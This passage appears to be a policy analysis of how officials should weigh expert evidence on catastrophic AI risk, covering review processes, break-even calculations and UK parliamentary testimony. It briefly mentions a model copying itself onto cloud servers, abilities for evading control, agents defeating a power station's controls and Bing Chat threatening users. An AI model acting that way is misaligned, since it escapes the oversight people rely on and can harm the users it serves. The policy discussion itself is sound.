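In October 2026 a Bloomberg editorial appeared to contradict the institute. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, the version republished in The Korea Times, described grim scenarios of AI killing everyone as "far from an expert consensus", citing the International AI Safety Report and two other reviews of the field. An official who compared the editorial with the institute's document might conclude that one of them must be wrong.

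| | Turing Institute | Bloomberg editorial |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Catastrophe of several possible kinds | Human extinction |
| Claim about experts | They broadly agree that it is realistically possible | They do not agree that it is likely |
| Period | Short to medium term | None stated |

Both could be right. If 90 of 100 experts thought AI could plausibly cause a million deaths within ten years, and 15 thought it would probably cause extinction, there would be a consensus on the possibility of catastrophe but not on the likelihood of extinction. Williamson told the Guardian in October that he had not seen convincing evidence behind the percentages that some people in the industry quote for AI wiping out humanity. That view is consistent with his institute's warning about catastrophe.

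Claiming that experts lack a consensus takes less evidence than claiming that they have one, because a record of serious disagreement is enough. Such a record exists for loss of control. The House of Lords Library reports that experts disagree about when, "if ever", loss of control will become a significant risk. It also quotes the AI Security Institute's finding that some of the abilities a model would need to evade control are improving.

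The editors go further and write that numerous technical analyses have found extinction threats "all but implausible". They name none of these analyses, and RAND's team could not rule extinction out. A lack of consensus that extinction is likely also doesn't show that experts agree it is unlikely, since they may not know.

### How two international reports handle review

Officials often cite an international report because so many experts support it. How fully those experts support it depends on who wrote the text and how objections were handled.

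A secretariat inside the UK's AI Security Institute supports Yoshua Bengio and the other writers of the International AI Safety Report, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. Experts from the countries that attended the 2023 summit sit on an advisory panel. The acknowledgements in Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) state that this panel "provided technical feedback only" and list reviewers from industry and from civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Royal Society and the Mozilla Foundation.

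Reviewers had no veto over the previous edition. According to the UK Government's page on the 2025 report, the chair and writers considered all feedback and included it "where needed". An organisation listed as a reviewer in the acknowledgements therefore had a chance to object, but does not necessarily agree with the text. The same applies to Bengio and Narayanan, who reviewed the British discussion paper in 2023.

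Bengio's team has been fairly open about disagreement. The UK Government's summary of the 2024 interim report describes it as highlighting areas of uncertainty, consensus or dissent, and lists among its findings that experts have different views on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. That finding is a good model for a national assessment because it names the exact point in dispute. Adding the reasons on each side would improve it by showing officials what evidence might settle the matter.

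The reviewers of Bengio's report include the Turing Institute, RAND, SaferAI and Good Ancestors Policy, the Australian charity behind the AI Legislation Stress Test. Its contributors include Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Turing Institute. Bengio's report, the Turing report and the Australian stress test therefore count as fewer than three independent sources. The overlap is acceptable in a small field, but an assessor who cites all three should mention it.

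The United Nations General Assembly created its scientific panel by a resolution in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all of them must disclose conflicts of interest. Their yearly summary must be relevant to policy but not recommend specific policies. They took their first report, a preliminary one, to Geneva in July 2026, after only a few months in their posts.

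Bengio and his writers decide which review comments to accept, so their report can keep a sharply worded minority view that they find persuasive and leave out a reviewer's objection. On the UN panel, people who disagree write the report together. Forty authors from many countries will probably settle on milder wording, and a bland sentence may hide strong disagreement. Readers can't see either effect in the finished text. Before quoting either report as the view of its experts, an official should find out whether they all approved the sentence and where a dissenter could have recorded an objection.

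The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts, along with the authors' response to each. A government could make the review of a national AI assessment more transparent by doing the same, leaving out classified details. Readers could then see which objections the authors accepted or rejected, and why.

### Rewriting an interview finding

Gladstone's report is a useful source for practice. Its passage on companies' poor preparations for loss of control drew on three of the more than 200 people consulted, as Mowshowitz noticed. An official in a hurry might summarise the passage like this:

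> Insiders confirm that leading AI companies are unprepared for loss of control, which is now likely.

"Insiders" hides the number of people, and "confirm" treats their accounts as proof. "Leading AI companies" turns an unknown number of companies into all of them. The final clause is a forecast that three people's views of their preparations can't support. A version that met the British and American standards might read:

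> In a project for the US State Department that ended in February 2024, three of more than 200 people consulted described AI companies' preparations for loss of control as poor. The project team chose people for their knowledge and did not ask all of them a standard question, so these accounts do not show how common the problem was. The accounts are anonymous and may all concern one company. It is likely (55–75%) that at least one leading company had serious gaps in its preparations at that time. Analytic confidence is low because the judgement rests on three accounts that nobody outside the project can check. The three people may have been unusually worried, or may not have known about all of the plans. Their accounts do not support an estimate of how likely loss of control is today. Inspecting companies' current plans for shutting down their systems would raise or lower confidence.

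The first paragraph contains only what people reported and how the team found those people. The second gives the judgement, states the probability and the confidence in separate sentences, and includes two other explanations. "Likely" is the drafter's own choice. A reviewer might argue for "highly likely", on the grounds that few companies in a new industry have complete emergency plans, and the two could then discuss the evidence for a specific claim.

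The new version is about ten times as long as the old one, and a minister may read only the assessment's summary. Summaries tend to leave out qualifications, so the drafter should also write a short version for it: "Three anonymous accounts from 2023–24 suggest that at least one AI company was poorly prepared for loss of control. They do not show how common this was, or how likely loss of control is now."

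## Deciding how much evidence is enough to act

How much evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do, how much harm a mistake would do and how easily officials could reverse the decision. Three anonymous accounts of poor preparations at an AI company are a good reason to send an inspector, but not nearly enough reason to shut the company down.

Research does the least harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary, because the government loses some money but still learns something. A rule that companies must disclose test results and incidents takes up their staff's time and may expose trade secrets, but Parliament can repeal it. Halting a technology for years could do far more harm, since patients might miss out on new treatments and engineers who move abroad may not come back. Short halts are easier to justify. WSOC-TV reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive,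 Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety.

A government that acts early may impose unnecessary measures, but waiting for better evidence may let the harm happen first. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Andy Burnham faced it when the AI Security Institute warned about the pace of AI. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, the institute called itself "highly uncertain", yet Burnham treated its warning as a reason to act. Much of what he asked for would produce information, since he wanted developers to disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. An uncertain judgement supports measures like these much better than it would support a ban.

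### A break-even calculation

Suppose a government could monitor AI agents in power stations and banks for five years at a cost of $0.1 billion. Monitoring would cut the chance of a $20 billion disaster by a fifth. If the chance without monitoring is p, the expected saving is

p × 1/5 × $20 billion = p × $4 billion.

This equals the cost when p is 0.1/4, or 2.5%. The table shows the result for four expert estimates.

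| Chance of disaster | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40 million | −$60 million |
| 5% | $200 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $400 million | $300 million |
| 50% | $2 billion | $1.9 billion |

Suppose monitoring is worth paying for only if the chance of a catastrophe is above 2.5%. Experts whose estimates are split between 1% and 10% will then disagree about whether to pay for it, while those split between 5% and 50% should all support it, even though their estimates are much further apart in percentage points. An official who works out the break-even point first can therefore ask experts whether the chance is above or below 2.5%, which is an easier question than what the exact chance is.

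The calculation can also be used to value another expert panel. Suppose a minister thinks the 1% and 10% camps are equally likely to be right. Her average estimate is 5.5%, so she should pay for monitoring, which has an expected net gain of $120 million. A panel that established for certain which camp is right would save her $60 million if it is the 1% camp, because she would not pay for monitoring. There is a 50% chance of that, so she should pay at most $30 million for the panel.

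Real studies are worth less. If a study identifies the right camp four times in five and favours the 1% camp, her new estimate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

That estimate is still above 2.5%, so she would pay for monitoring whatever the study found, and the study would be worth nothing for this decision. A study that was right nine times in ten could lower her estimate to 1.9% and change her mind, which makes it worth about $12 million. Another round of discussion is unlikely to be that reliable, since four months of discussion hardly changed the forecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament. A direct test of whether AI agents can get past a power station's controls might be more reliable.

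Even a perfect study would be worth nothing to the 5% and 50% camps, because both already support monitoring. It could still matter for a different decision. If the measure cost $1 billion and worked equally well, the break-even point would be 25%. These two camps would then disagree, while the 1% and 10% camps would both reject the measure.

Waiting for a study also delays the monitoring. If the danger is spread evenly over the five years and a perfect study takes one of them, the minister's expected gain from waiting is $110 million, less than the $120 million from starting at once. She could also start monitoring and run the study at the same time, which makes most sense if she can cancel the contract and recover some of the money.

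### What the calculation leaves out

The estimate that monitoring cuts the chance of disaster by a fifth is itself an expert judgement, often with less evidence behind it than the probability. If the cut is only a twentieth, the break-even point rises to 10%. The calculation also counts only money, so it ignores deaths unless someone puts a price on them. It doesn't show whether the people who pay for the measure are the ones it protects. Side effects can matter too, since monitoring might catch ordinary faults or slow urgent repairs.

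Many people insure their houses because they are willing to pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin. A government can reasonably do the same, but how much more it should pay is a political choice.

The method does not work for the largest losses. For a loss of $20 trillion, the break-even probability of the $0.1 billion measure is 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. No panel has shown that it can tell whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than that. Almost any measure would appear to pass the test, including a useless one whose supporters overestimated its effect.

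### The argument over evidence-based policy

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from appearing. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it, so outsiders couldn't learn from them. The available evidence is also skewed towards harms that are easy to measure in a laboratory, and companies that stand to lose from regulation pay for much of the research. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

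Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems (by banning some uses, for example), from "process" rules, which govern how developers work (by making them register models or report incidents, for example). They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule will produce evidence. They list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and Britain only one, a government AI institute.

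This argument is persuasive for registration, where a mistake mostly means unnecessary paperwork. Outside risk assessments are more expensive, because skilled testers are scarce and need access to secret models. Casper and colleagues reply that the biggest developers have already promised to do much of this. That answers the objection for OpenAI, but not for a start-up that might one day fall under the same rules.

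They also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' demands for more proof. That history is a good reason to ask who is demanding more evidence and what they stand to gain, but it doesn't show that any particular demand is unreasonable. They chose examples in which the danger turned out to be real. In 1976, by contrast, the US government vaccinated over 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare nerve disorder.

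One of their targets is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues call the article's proposed milestones too vague to be workable and point out that five of its authors had company ties it did not disclose. In 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors published a successor in Science, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, which argues that policy should draw on evidence and speed up its production. The co-authors included Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had criticised the Gladstone report for its lack of science.

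The two sides are now fairly close on gathering evidence. Even the 2024 article supported incident reporting and a registry, though it gave regulators no particular role in either. The main difference is that Casper and colleagues want the law to make companies produce the evidence, since a company that documents a danger voluntarily may have the document used against it in court.

### The case against costly rules

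Opponents of early regulation make the serious argument that a rule's costs are certain and begin at once, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen. Speculation can also support opposite policies, since one person can imagine an AI escaping control and another can imagine a hostile country overtaking a cautious one. In 2024 the US congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues opposed a Californian AI safety bill because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand AI's "marginal risk", meaning the danger it adds to that of ordinary computing.

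Marginal risk is a useful test because restricting a model achieves little if a criminal can already find the same instructions with a search engine. But waiting to act until someone has measured the marginal risk of a catastrophe could mean waiting until one happens. The incidents of 2026 have also weakened Lofgren's objection somewhat, though they involved no mass casualties.

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown and suggested that AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. SC Media's *Trump pushes back on Anthropic CEO's call for an AI slowdown* reports that President Trump rejected the idea, citing the race with China, and that security specialists doubted Russia or China would comply with a pause. One of them, Derek Banks of Black Hills Information Security, said that attackers were using AI to run known techniques faster and more widely, not to invent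 new ones. His observation doesn't show what the next models will do, but his remedy, the basic security work that companies have long neglected, makes sense whether or not Amodei's forecast is right.

### Planning without a probability

Officials can work out what they would need in a crisis even without agreement on the probabilities. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without estimating how likely this is, officials can work out who would notice if it happened today, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud company to shut the machines down.

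Their method starts with a library of scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber attacks. To avoid filling it with similar scenarios, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario with each of the eight combinations. Too many similar scenarios can skew planning. Of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities favoured responses to attacks.

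Raters then judge each government capability against each scenario. They ask whether the capability would apply, whether officials could deploy it in time and whether anything else could replace it, then score its effectiveness and side effects. Finally, the government chooses a rule for setting priorities. A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing serious harm, while a "worst-case" rule favours those that are irreplaceable in the most severe scenarios.

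In a pilot, two capabilities ranked near the top under most rules: getting institutions to act, and acting jointly with other countries. Under a rule that counted only decisive measures, the ability to contain deployed AI systems ranked first, and getting institutions to act was decisive in only 4% of scenarios. These results are very preliminary because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of using an outside panel.

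A method that leaves out probabilities still relies on judgement. Mengesha and colleagues gave every scenario equal weight, so a far-fetched one counted as much as one that had nearly happened. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they picked the more severe. The method can help a government decide which capability to build first, but not whether to take the money for it from flood defences.

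Another approach is to estimate the damage from a standard disaster scenario. The US government has long required insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same for the most severe AI risks. For example, officials could ask every insurer what it would pay if a faulty AI agent disabled payment systems at 5,000 companies for ten days. Insurers know which companies they cover and for how much, so they can answer this much better than AI researchers can. The total would leave out uninsured losses and most of the harm to people, and it would not measure how likely the failure is. But it could supply the $20 billion in a break-even calculation, so experts would only have to judge whether the probability is high enough.

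Regulators can run a similar exercise to find out which firms would fail. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority test financial firms against a market shock driven by AI, according to The Independent's *UK financial system 'may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents'*. The committee warned that a "wait and see" approach could expose the public to serious harm. A stress test is an inexpensive response to that warning, and it is useful even if no shock comes because it can show a bank that it relies on a single AI supplier.

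### From testimony to a proposed law

In November 2026 another group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, went much further. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards. The MPs call for a new law and a regulator that could pause risky training and ban the release of a model (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

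Much of the evidence came from a hearing on 13 October. The hearing notice, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists 11 witnesses in three panels: four researchers and former AI company staff, four company representatives and three officials. The table traces some of the testimony to the recommendations.

| Testimony | What it supports | Recommendation | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
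| Officials said the rules are voluntary and the AI Security Institute cannot stop a release | The legal gap exists | A regulator with power to delay or ban release | Whether the regulator would make good decisions |
| Developers use different safety thresholds and judge their own models | There is no common standard | Independent checks of safety claims | What the checks would cost and who could do them |
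| OpenAI and Anthropic cannot always switch off models that other companies host | Withdrawing a dangerous model may fail | Stronger safeguards before irreversible releases | Which models are dangerous enough |
| Former staff described contracts and financial pressures that discourage warnings | Such pressures exist at some companies | Protected channels for whistleblowers | Very little, because the measure is cheap |

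The first row has the strongest support. Henry de Zoete runs the institute and Cat Little is the Cabinet Office's most senior official, so they know what powers the government has. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that both conceded the point in public, although it reflected badly on the government's arrangements. The third row also rests on an awkward admission. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that the two companies had promised to withdraw a model if shown convincing evidence of danger, then acknowledged that they don't always control it.

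OpenAI's representative, Tom Duff Gordon, offered the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that his company takes safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. The cancellation is reasonable evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a product, but it is also compatible with the committee's complaint, because OpenAI set the standard and decided whether the model met it.

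The companies disagreed about the remedy. Anthropic's representative wanted mandatory rules, and Duff Gordon wanted some mandatory rules, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's representative preferred to talk about standards, and Meta's representative praised Britain's existing regulators. Support from two companies suggests that mandatory reporting is workable, though large developers may also find new rules easier to cope with than smaller rivals would.

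The committee handled testimony better than Gladstone did in some ways. Its witnesses spoke publicly under their own names, and MPs put the former employees' claims to the companies straight away. But the hearing was not a neutral inquiry into whether new rules were necessary. Infobae reports that the chair, Liam Byrne, told Wired he wanted it to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. A day after the hearing, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne promised to propose "the new rules Britain needs". The first panel included people who had left AI companies over safety concerns, and no panel consisted of independent sceptics.

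This matters most for the broadest claim in the report, that frontier AI is "advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee supports it with four passages of oral evidence, which probably come from the first panel, judging by their low question numbers. Insiders can describe risks that their companies failed to manage, but it is much harder to tell whether AI is advancing faster than risk management, and a few witnesses can't settle that question.

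In its summary the committee gives neither a probability of catastrophe nor a cost for its proposals. It relies partly on a different argument, that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. Using the top of a range of OECD estimates, the MPs calculate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If safety rules increased adoption, they could pay for themselves even if the chance of catastrophe were tiny. But former AI researchers are the wrong witnesses on whether safety rules would increase adoption, because that depends on how businesses and consumers behave.

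Creating a power to pause training would cause far less disruption than using it, although it sounds like the most drastic proposal. Some companies might move work abroad in anticipation, but most of the disruption would come only if the regulator ordered a pause. Testimony that no such power exists is therefore fairly good support for creating one. Before the regulator used it, it would need evidence about a particular model, and ministers would need to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The committee assigns that decision to ministers because they answer to Parliament, and wants the AI Security Institute to supply the technical evidence.
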